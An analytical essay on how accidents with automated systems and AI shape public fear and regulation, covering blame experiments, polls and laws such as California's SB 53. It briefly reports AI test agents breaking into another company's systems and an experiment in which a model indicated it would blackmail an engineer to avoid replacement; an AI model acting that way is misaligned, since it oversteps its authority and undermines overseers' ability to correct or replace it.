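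| Three Mile Island, 1979 | no deaths; $1 billion cleanup | shutdown of similar reactors | about 40 | emergency plans for all plants | about 510 |
| Stock market crash, 2010 | $1 trillion fall, mostly brief | trading pauses for S&P 500 shares | 35 | pauses for Russell 1000 shares | 127 |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | $460 million | fine under an existing rule | 441 | reliability of exchanges' systems | 840 |
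| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 deaths | new instructions for pilots | 9 | grounding; certification law | 135; 790 |
| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | 1 death | suspension of Uber in Arizona | 8 | national crash reporting | 1,199 |
| Cruise, 2023 | 1 serious injury | suspension of Cruise in California | 22 | state law on driverless cars | 361 |

How quickly governments respond to an accident seems to depend more on whether an agency already has the authority to act than on how many people died. The plane crash that killed 189 people led at first to a few pages of instructions, while a market crash that killed no one led to a new trading rule in five weeks. The FAA, the SEC and the two states all had that authority, and each took its first step within 35 days of the accident. When the response needed a new statute, it took about a year in California and more than two years in Congress.

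Unlike the response to the 11 September attacks, each of these responses stayed within a single industry, and none created a new department or gave the government broad new powers. The most substantial, the law that followed the 737 MAX crashes, mainly changed how one agency supervises aircraft manufacturers.

### The accidents nobody writes about

Seven events are far too few to support a general rule, and these were chosen because laws followed them. Accidents that changed nothing are seldom studied because case studies of them are harder to write and less interesting to publish.

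Selective case studies can greatly exaggerate how often accidents lead to new laws. Suppose 10 of 100 serious accidents with automated machines lead to a new law. If researchers write about all 10 but only 5 of the other 90, a reader of the 15 case studies will conclude that two accidents in three change the law, when only one in ten does.

Macrae's article mentions what may be one of the missing cases. In 2016 a Tesla with Autopilot engaged drove under the side of a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. In 2019 another Tesla did the same. Whatever regulators and the company did after the first crash did not prevent the second. Many accidents in factories, hospitals and armies that were never publicly investigated could also have been followed by similar ones.

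A better study would start by listing all accidents above a certain size, regardless of what followed, and then check whether new rules came within a fixed period after each one. The results would still depend on the period chosen. Under Birkland's two-year period, the national reporting order came far too late to count as a response to Tempe. The 2020 aviation law would count if the period started at the second 737 MAX crash, 658 days before the law, but not if it started at the first.

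Even a complete list might reveal little about a very large disaster. The deadliest automation failure in the table killed 346 people in two crashes, about an eighth of the toll on 11 September. A government that reacts moderately to hundreds of deaths could react quite differently to thousands. All the cases are American, and six of the seven involve industries that had specialized regulators before the accident. The national response was slowest for self-driving cars, where regulators had fewer rules to work with.

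## Polls and experiments on reactions to harm by machines

The CNET prediction seems to depend on the assumption that a disaster caused by a machine would frighten people more than an equal disaster caused by a person. Governments have usually responded to accidents with new rules for one industry, so without this assumption it is hard to see why an accident would produce a response like the one to 11 September. Researchers have tested parts of the assumption with surveys about risk and experiments using hypothetical accidents. Pollsters have also repeated some questions for years, before and after real accidents.

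### Dread and unfamiliarity

Paul Slovic, an American psychologist, summarized a decade of research on public fear of technology in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether the harm is delayed and whether scientists understand it. The ratings mostly reduced to two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Hazards score high on dread if they seem uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once, and high on unfamiliarity if they are new, invisible or poorly understood.

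Dread predicted how risky people thought a hazard was, and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, much better than death counts did. People could estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but they ranked the hazards differently when asked about risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, for example, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 hazards, while experts ranked it twentieth.

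Slovic also argued that the effect of an accident depends on what people think it reveals. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond their families because people understand trains, while a small reactor accident can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Autonomous systems are new and hard to understand or control, so this reasoning gives the CNET prediction some psychological support. However, Three Mile Island was one of Slovic's main examples, and American reactor orders had collapsed before that accident.

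Slovic then worked with geographers and other researchers on how alarm spreads. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern. They argued that news of a hazard passes through scientists, journalists, campaign groups and friends, any of whom may exaggerate it or play it down, and that people act on the version that reaches them. People may stop buying a product or demand regulation, which can hurt companies that had nothing to do with the accident. This account is more useful for tracing a reaction afterwards than for forecasting one, because it allows for both strong and weak reactions.

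### The same act by a person and by a machine

Nuclear reactors and trains differ in many ways, so Slovic's comparisons can't isolate the effect of a machine making the decision. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) tried to isolate it with dozens of short stories, each in two versions that differed only in whether a person or a machine acted. They recruited 5,904 Americans online and randomly assigned 150 to 200 of them to read each version.

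In one story, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half of them for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50 per cent chance of success. When the evacuation failed and many people died, readers rated the decision as more harmful and less moral if the algorithm had made it than if the politician had. They also preferred the politician when the evacuation succeeded. When the decision-maker chose to save half the town for certain, the ratings were nearly the same. Readers therefore seem to have disliked a machine gambling with lives, even when the gamble succeeded.

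Hidalgo and colleagues explain most of their results with the rule that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. People think a politician who tried to save everyone and failed meant well, but they see an algorithm that did the same as a defective product.

In four stories about road accidents, readers also considered the accident more harmful when the car was driverless. In each story, a supermarket's driver or driverless car hits a pedestrian or a dog. The victim either runs into the road or is on the pavement when the car swerves to avoid a falling tree. The difference was small in most of the stories but large when the car avoided the tree and seriously injured a pedestrian.

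These results support the CNET assumption only for some kinds of harm. Readers judged the person more harshly than the machine in stories about plagiarism, biased hiring or cleaning a bathroom with the national flag. They judged the machine more harshly mainly when somebody could get hurt. Even then, they were rating harm and morality, which doesn't show that they feared what machines would do next.

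Some findings of this kind may also fail to replicate. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people blamed a human repairman for diverting a runaway train so that it killed one miner instead of four, but blamed a robot for failing to divert it. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight difference in the same direction, which could have been due to chance.

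In one study, readers held a company more responsible for an advertisement that caused outrage if an AI system had designed it than if a human marketer had. A company that replaces its staff with software may therefore take on blame that those staff would have shared.

### Blame when a person and a car share control

Many automated systems still have a person who is supposed to step in. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues) studied cars with a main driver and a backup driver, each of which could be a human or a machine. Somebody died in every story, and readers rated each driver on a 100-point scale.

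The researchers compared two kinds of mistake. In a "bad intervention", the main driver is on a safe course and the backup driver swerves into a pedestrian. Readers put more blame on the driver who had made the mistake, by about 64 points in the first study, and whether that driver was human made no reliable difference. In a "missed intervention", the main driver heads for a pedestrian and the backup driver does nothing, so both are at fault. Readers blamed the human more in all five studies, but the size of the difference varied widely.

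| Study | People | What they read | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | short descriptions of a crash | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | short descriptions of a crash | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | dilemmas in which either choice kills someone | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

The human's presence also reduced the blame on the machine. In the second study, readers gave a fully automated car, or its manufacturer, a blame score of 75.6. The score fell to 59.5 when a human was the backup and to 48.5 when the human was the main driver and the machine was the backup.

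Awad and colleagues warn that the public may react too weakly to faults in such cars, and that juries may not hold manufacturers liable. They therefore suggest that national safety rules might work better than court cases. The fifth study gives that warning only limited support. It repeated the fourth study with a sample that matched the American population, and 33 of 40 demographic groups still blamed the human more. But the difference in blame was only a quarter as large as in the fourth study, and a bias of 2.6 points out of 100 would probably change few verdicts.

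These results differ from those of Hidalgo and colleagues, whose readers judged human drivers less harshly than driverless cars, probably because the studies differed in whether the human made a mistake. In Hidalgo's stories nobody did, because a tree fell or a pedestrian ran out, and readers were willing to excuse a human for bad luck. In the missed interventions, the human had failed to prevent a death. Readers of the missed interventions could also compare two drivers in the same crash, whereas Hidalgo's readers saw only one.

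The Tempe crash in March 2018 was a missed intervention, since neither Uber's car nor its distracted operator braked in time. Awad and colleagues had collected the data for their first three studies before it happened. The press focused on the operator, and prosecutors later charged her but not Uber, as one would expect from the studies. This single case is weak evidence, though, because prosecutors have to consider what they can prove as well as whom the public blames.

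The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were closer to a bad intervention, in which a machine overrides a person who was doing the right thing. Awad and colleagues thought the public was most likely to over-react to this kind of case. Congress did respond more strongly to those crashes than to the Tempe crash, but they also killed 346 people rather than one.

### How much safer a driverless car has to be

Other researchers have asked people, before any accident happens, how much risk they would accept. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu and colleagues asked 499 people whether various rates of traffic deaths were acceptable, with some judging self-driving cars and others ordinary ones. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as ordinary cars for the same share of people to accept them. Half of the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundredth of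 the road risk at the time.

In an example from Peter Norvig, half of American cars drive themselves and yearly deaths fall from 42,000 to 31,000. If both halves cover the same distance, human drivers account for 21,000 deaths and the automated cars for 10,000, which makes the automated cars about twice as safe. That is well short of what Liu's respondents wanted, so holding the cars to that standard could mean 11,000 more deaths a year.

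Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, who also worked on the blame studies, looked for the reasons in three experiments with 4,566 people, published in 2021. One was a general distrust of algorithms. Another was that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver does not seem safer to them than their own driving. This second reason has nothing to do with dread, and it may not apply to a power grid or a trading system, which few people imagine they could run better themselves.

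These demands are much stricter than the blame studies suggest. The difference again depends partly on whether a human is involved, because Liu's respondents were judging the risk of a self-driving car and had no careless driver to blame. They were also deciding in advance whether to permit the risk, and refusing in a survey has no consequences for them. People may be less strict when they want the product. In early 2017, 78 per cent of Americans were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, but 59 per cent wanted some automated features in their next vehicle, according to Fortune (2017).

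### Drivers before and after Tempe

The 78 per cent figure comes from the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organization that has surveyed drivers about self-driving cars for years. Its surveys are the best available record of public fear before and after a death caused by an autonomous system. The table shows the share of drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle.

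| Early 2017 | December 2017 | April 2018 | Early 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 63% | 73% | 71% | 55% | 68% | 66% | 61% |

The April 2018 survey took place a few weeks after the Tempe crash. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, connected the ten-point rise with recent accidents, including Tempe. The 2019 survey had 1,008 respondents (Insurance Journal, 2019). If the earlier surveys were about as large, the rise is too big to be a sampling error.

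It is harder to say how much of the rise in fear was due to the Tempe accident, because a Tesla driver also died in a crash in California that March, as Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) pointed out. Fear had also been higher in early 2017, before either death. The two accidents together reversed at most two-thirds of the fall in fear during 2017.

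A year later the figure was still 71 per cent, which the Los Angeles Times' *The American public is still very afraid of self-driving cars, survey finds* (2019) described as virtually unchanged. By 2022 it had fallen to 55 per cent, so if the Tempe crash did raise fear, the effect probably lasted more than one year but less than four.

Later surveys cast doubt on accidents as the main cause of these changes. Fear rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. This rise was larger than the one after Tempe, and no accident as well known as Tempe explains it. After a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the next survey showed that fear had fallen by two points. In 2025, 61 per cent of respondents were afraid and another 26 per cent were unsure, according to My Central Oregon's *AAA*.

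Unfamiliarity does not fully explain the pattern either. According to the 2019 Insurance Journal article, drivers whose cars had features such as automatic emergency braking were 68 per cent more likely to trust semi-autonomous cars, but people who already trusted automation may have been more likely to buy those cars. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that drivers grew more comfortable with fully automated trains but less comfortable with robotaxis, even though robotaxis became much more common. Drivers’ most frequent worry was a malfunction.

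### Before and after the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Two polling organizations asked the same question before and after the attack, and neither found much change.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October 2026, 62 per cent of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The 2025 figure published by Government Technology, 58 per cent, isn't comparable with the 2026 one because it includes adults who are not registered to vote.

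In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53 per cent of respondents in late September expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, while 34 per cent expected more good than harm. These figures had changed little since March.

Reuters and Ipsos have asked Americans about AI's effect on society every month since March. The share who called the effect negative rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, a record for the question, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*, and the margin for the difference between two such polls is about 4, so the rise could be due to chance. Both polls also took place after the July attack, so comparing them cannot measure its immediate effect.

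Because the polls in each pair were taken months apart, neither pair would show a sharp rise in fear in late July that had faded by September. The polls are better evidence against a large and lasting rise. The later polls came after AI company leaders had called for a slowdown and an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over the danger, events that, if anything, should have made people more afraid.

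Under Slovic's theory, the reaction should have been stronger, because the break-ins were an unfamiliar kind of failure that might be a sign of worse to come. The response may have been weak because nobody died, or because many people already expected something similar. In August 2025, 67 per cent of Americans told pollsters that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people could not control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). For these people, the break-ins may only have confirmed an existing belief.

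Two of the September polls also bear on the CNET assumption. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 per cent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, found that most people worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, but more people worried about humans using it to harm others. So at least for AI, Americans seem more afraid of misuse than of accidents. But these questions do not compare equal harms. Someone might think misuse is more likely and still find a disaster caused by a machine more frightening if it happened.

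### What the questions ask

The share of Americans who seem to expect an AI disaster depends heavily on how the question is worded. In October 2026, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked people to rate several risks from the growth of AI. Seventy-three per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

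| Poll, autumn 2026 | What people considered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, in Quinnipiac University Poll | whether future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in CNA | whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% of voters say it could |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | how high the risk of human extinction is | 33% say high |

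Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could reasonably be concerned and agree that it "could" happen, but not call the risk high. None of these answers gives a probability. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for probabilities, the public gave an AI-driven disaster by 2050 a much lower chance than experts did. So people may be very worried about AI even if they think a disaster is less likely than experts do.

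Large majorities say they want regulation. Quinnipiac found that 91 per cent thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. When it asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86 per cent said yes and 9 per cent said no. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by The Associated Press and the research organization NORC in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

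Voters who want guardrails may not support a particular law, because they can imagine whatever guardrails seem sensible, while a bill has to specify who must do what and what happens if they refuse. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74 per cent of voters in Harris polls for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. This is somewhat closer to a real proposal, but it doesn't specify whether the agency could stop a company from releasing a product.

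People are also less willing to stop AI development than to slow it. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options on the pace of development, 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the CBS News poll, most people thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. A politician could therefore cite these polls to defend either a strict law or a weak one.

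The demand for regulation predates the break-ins. In August 2025, nearly a year before them, 68 per cent of Americans told Ipsos that the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety. The later questions used different wording, so their results cannot show whether support has grown since.

### From imagined accidents to political pressure

People reading about an invented crash know that nobody died. Awad and colleagues accept that this may affect participants' answers, although they cite research suggesting that it matters more when people predict their own behaviour than when they judge somebody else's. They see a bigger problem in having participants judge each crash in isolation, whereas after a real accident people also see upsetting details, read opinion columns and hear from community leaders. An experiment like this can measure first reactions fairly well but miss most of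 what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification.

Fear after a real accident does not necessarily become political pressure. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have loosened the rules for driverless cars, although AAA found in both of its surveys that year that most drivers were afraid to ride in one. Public fear was about as high the following year, when the bill stalled in the Senate.

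Part of the reason is that most polls count how many people hold an opinion, while politicians also care how strongly people hold it. Suppose 86 of every 100 voters support a safety standard and 9 oppose it, as in the Quinnipiac poll. If two of the supporters and four of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a politician would lose votes by supporting the standard. An accident can change this result without changing the poll numbers, by making more of the supporters care enough to change their vote.

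An accident could also strengthen demands that have little to do with it. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 per cent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and about two-thirds of Americans in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll opposed building new data centres. Campaigners on both issues already have supporters, and they could use the policy window after an AI disaster to get laws passed that would do nothing to prevent another.

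Voters could express these worries in the November 2026 congressional elections, and Reuters called AI a significant campaign issue, but worried voters had no obvious choice. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, yet few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

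## Laws written in advance and the case for not waiting

Between 2024 and July 2026, the European Union and three American states enacted laws dealing with serious or catastrophic harm from AI. None of these laws followed an AI disaster, so it seems that forecasts can change policy without one, although the American bills became much weaker before they passed.

### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, the strictest of the American proposals, never became law. It covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined two kinds of "critical harm". The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a lightly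 supervised model doing something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as mass casualties.

Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training ($10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing), and 30 per cent for later violations.

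Supporters of SB 1047 openly based their case on a forecast. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, they conceded that existing models lacked the capabilities they feared, but thought that models trained in the next couple of years might have them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he complained that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He also objected that it singled out expensive models, when small, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used for risky work. In the previous month he had signed more than a dozen bills addressing what he called "specific, known risks".

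The legislature had used a model's size as a stand-in for its danger because nobody can test a model before it exists. Newsom wanted rules based on a system's actual risk, but those can apply only once there is a system to examine. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the veto a missed opportunity in a statement and said he hoped to pass safeguards while there was still time to act "before a catastrophe occurs".

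### From a forecast to a transparency law

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) defended acting before anyone has observed the harm. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. The comparison makes AI forecasting seem somewhat more reliable than it is, since physicists can calculate the size of a nuclear blast, while Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the science of testing AI as immature. They also cited the "evidence dilemma", a phrase from an international report on AI safety. Early precautions may prove useless, but by the time the evidence is strong, it may be too late for precautions to work.

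They also supplied something closer to the trajectory analysis Newsom had asked for. In February 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Unlike the forecasts behind SB 1047, these were based on tests of real models and covered only the next few months, so people could soon check them.

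Newsom signed a second bill from the same senator, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of the following:

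- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The legislature acted on a prediction that specialists disputed. In the act's findings, it cited the governor's report and expressed concern about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Bommasani and colleagues had listed all three among the risks for which the evidence was unclear but growing, and noted that some experts thought such harm was decades away while others expected it within months.

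Legislators also received more dramatic forecasts. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for the members who would vote, cited a statement in which several hundred AI experts called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A footnote on how soon AI might match people referred to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The analysis also cited experiments, including one in which a model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

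The resulting duties are light. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Any developer of an advanced model must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The act sets no safety standard that a model must pass.

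SB 53 in effect requires companies to make their own forecasts. It does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material", so two companies that both put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent might disagree about whether that risk is material.

Legislators had responded to opponents' objections by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that the law also does not address disinformation, discrimination or environmental damage. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders may learn little from them.

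Forecasts alone don't explain why SB 53 passed. Anthropic supported the bill, and according to the bill's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. The law mostly made an existing practice compulsory, which is much easier than imposing one the industry has refused.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The December text defined a critical harm as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without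 adequate specificity". The same firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act into line with California's. They appear to have adopted California's lower threshold of just over 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The New York law remains stricter in one respect, requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours. But it omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Polk notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

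Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets a far lower threshold. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died and two if it disrupted critical infrastructure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. According to the act's preamble, these could include major accidents and unintended problems in controlling a model, so the act is partly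 a response to forecasts too.

### Legal thresholds and forecasting thresholds

The figures in the American laws are close to those in the forecasting questions.

| Law or question | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incident | 1, or serious harm to one person's health | serious harm, no figure |
| SB 53 | more than 50, counting serious injuries | more than $1 billion |
| LEAP survey | 50 | $100 billion |
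| RAISE Act, December 2025 text | 100 | $1 billion |
| Metaculus, smaller disaster | 100 | $1 billion |
| SB 1047 | "mass casualties" | $500 million |

Despite the similarity, the laws and the questions cover different events. If criminals tell an AI agent to attack a power grid and it carries out the attack on its own, causing $2 billion in damage, the attack meets California's definition, but Metaculus would exclude it as misuse. If an AI control system misreads a sensor and causes a $2 billion blackout, Metaculus would probably count it, but California would not, because the system didn't do anything like a crime or escape anyone's control.

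The invented lorry crash of 2014 shows the same gap. It killed 64 people, enough to meet SB 53's threshold, but the lorries braked for a misread sign in fog, which is not murder or assault, so the crash would fall outside the definition even if an advanced model had been driving. SB 1047 came somewhat closer to covering it, since it included conduct equivalent to recklessness or gross negligence. The American laws therefore deal mainly with AI that helps with weapons, commits crimes or slips out of control. They hardly address the accident Wallach and Allen expected, in which ordinary software makes a bad decision in a situation nobody foresaw. The EU's definition does cover that kind of accident, though the EU regulates cars and lorries mainly through separate vehicle laws.

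SB 53 also excludes losses in the value of shares, so the brief $1 trillion fall in the 2010 stock market crash would not have qualified.

### Waiting for a Chernobyl

Some people in the industry think governments will manage no more than laws like these until something terrible happens. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about AI for years, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the chief executive of an AI company had said this to him in private. According to Russell, the executive thought the best possible outcome was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, "because that would get governments to regulate".

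Russell did not name the executive, so nobody else can confirm the remark or its context, and he was not recommending that anyone wait. But the argument is worth answering whoever made it. California's record gives it some support, since a bill that could have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model failed there, and the one that passed mainly requires companies to produce documents.

The best argument against waiting for a disaster before writing laws is that the disaster may not produce the right law, and Chernobyl is a good example. The explosion in April 1986 killed about 30 people within months and exposed many more to radiation. By September, governments had agreed on a treaty requiring countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could cross borders, which is fast for a treaty. Yet the three other reactors at Chernobyl went back into service, and the last ran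 until December 2000.

Chernobyl also had warnings. A reactor of the same design partly melted near Leningrad in 1975, and tests in Lithuania in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power, a flaw that contributed to the explosion three years later. The designers knew about the flaw and had not fixed it. Officials who disregard a modest warning may well need a catastrophe to move them, as the executive believed. But nobody can ensure that a catastrophe large enough to persuade governments will also be small enough to recover from.

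The belief can also be partly self-fulfilling. A company that expects no serious law before a disaster has little reason to lobby for one, and legislators who hear that a bill is hopeless have little reason to draft it. Kingdon's research suggests that waiting would be a mistake even if the executive is right, because after a disaster governments tend to adopt proposals that somebody has already written.

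### Did the Hindenburg end airship travel?

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford University, fears that a disaster would destroy confidence in AI. In February 2026 he told The Guardian that the Hindenburg's crash had killed global interest in airships and that AI faced a real risk of a similar disaster. His examples, which Landymore reported in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, were a deadly software update for self-driving cars and an AI decision that brings down a major company. He blamed the risk on commercial pressure to release a promising technology before anyone had tested it properly.

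The history supports only part of the comparison. The German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, killing 36 people, and the crash ended scheduled airship travel. The older Graf Zeppelin was on its way back from Brazil at the time and never carried paying passengers again after that flight. A new airship flew in 1938, but the United States would not sell Germany the helium that would have made it safe, and it never entered passenger service.

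But much of the world had lost interest in airships before 1937. Britain gave up its airship programme after the R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people. The US Navy's Akron crashed in 1933, killing 73 people, twice as many as the Hindenburg, and the Navy built no more large rigid airships after losing the Macon in 1935. Aeroplanes were also about to take over the transatlantic route, and Pan American began carrying passengers on it in 1939. Smaller airships without a rigid frame, called blimps, stayed in American military service until 1962.

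The Hindenburg therefore resembles Three Mile Island, which is blamed for a collapse in reactor orders that had already happened. Both accidents ended, or seemed to end, a technology that was already losing customers. AI in 2026, by contrast, has fast-growing use and no obvious replacement. People who stop trusting one AI product can also switch to another. Waymo, for instance, expanded after Cruise's accident in San Francisco. A disaster involving a model that thousands of businesses depended on might spread distrust more widely, but those businesses would also have a strong reason to want the model repaired.

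Wooldridge expects a catastrophic accident to drive customers away, while the unnamed executive expects it to prompt governments to step in. Both could happen, but governments have less need to regulate a product that people have stopped buying.

### Rules made in a panic

If a disaster does bring regulation, the rules may be bad. Legislators under pressure to act have little time to find out what went wrong, and people with old proposals can present them as a response to the emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act, for example, long before anyone had explained how the attacks of 11 September succeeded. Congress set expiry dates on several of the new surveillance powers but made most of them permanent in 2006.

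Rules written quickly are not always worse, although the usual conclusion is that governments should write them calmly, in advance. The SEC's first trading pauses after the 2010 stock market crash were quick but sensible, because they were temporary and dealt with a narrow problem that the agency already understood. A law written in advance usually leaves more time for correction, but it can miss the real danger as easily as a law written in a panic, because nobody has yet seen the kind of accident it is supposed to prevent. Newsom feared that SB 1047, by covering only the largest and most expensive models, would give the public "a false sense of security".

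### Warning shots that nobody hears

People can get used to small accidents, which is a problem for a more hopeful version of the executive's argument, that governments will learn from these warning shots. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttles' booster rockets after several earlier flights. Because each shuttle had come home safely, NASA managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk rather than a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the normalization of deviance.

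Something similar could happen with AI. If agents break into computers every few months and nobody dies, people may conclude that the break-ins are unpleasant but survivable. Polls taken before and after July 2026 found little change in public fear, which is at least consistent with this. But the 2010 stock market crash changed the rules even though it did little lasting harm, because the SEC had the power to act. A warning shot seems to work best when it reaches an official whose job is to act on it, whether or not the public is alarmed.

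Reporting rules determine which warnings reach officials, and California's two bills set different thresholds. SB 1047 would have required developers to report any unrequested behavior by a model that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, a developer has to report tampering with a model, theft of a model or loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which can be property damage alone. The only category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators deliberately limited certain categories to incidents that cause actual harm. These limits spare companies a lot of paperwork, but they exclude many near misses, which would provide most of the useful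 warnings.

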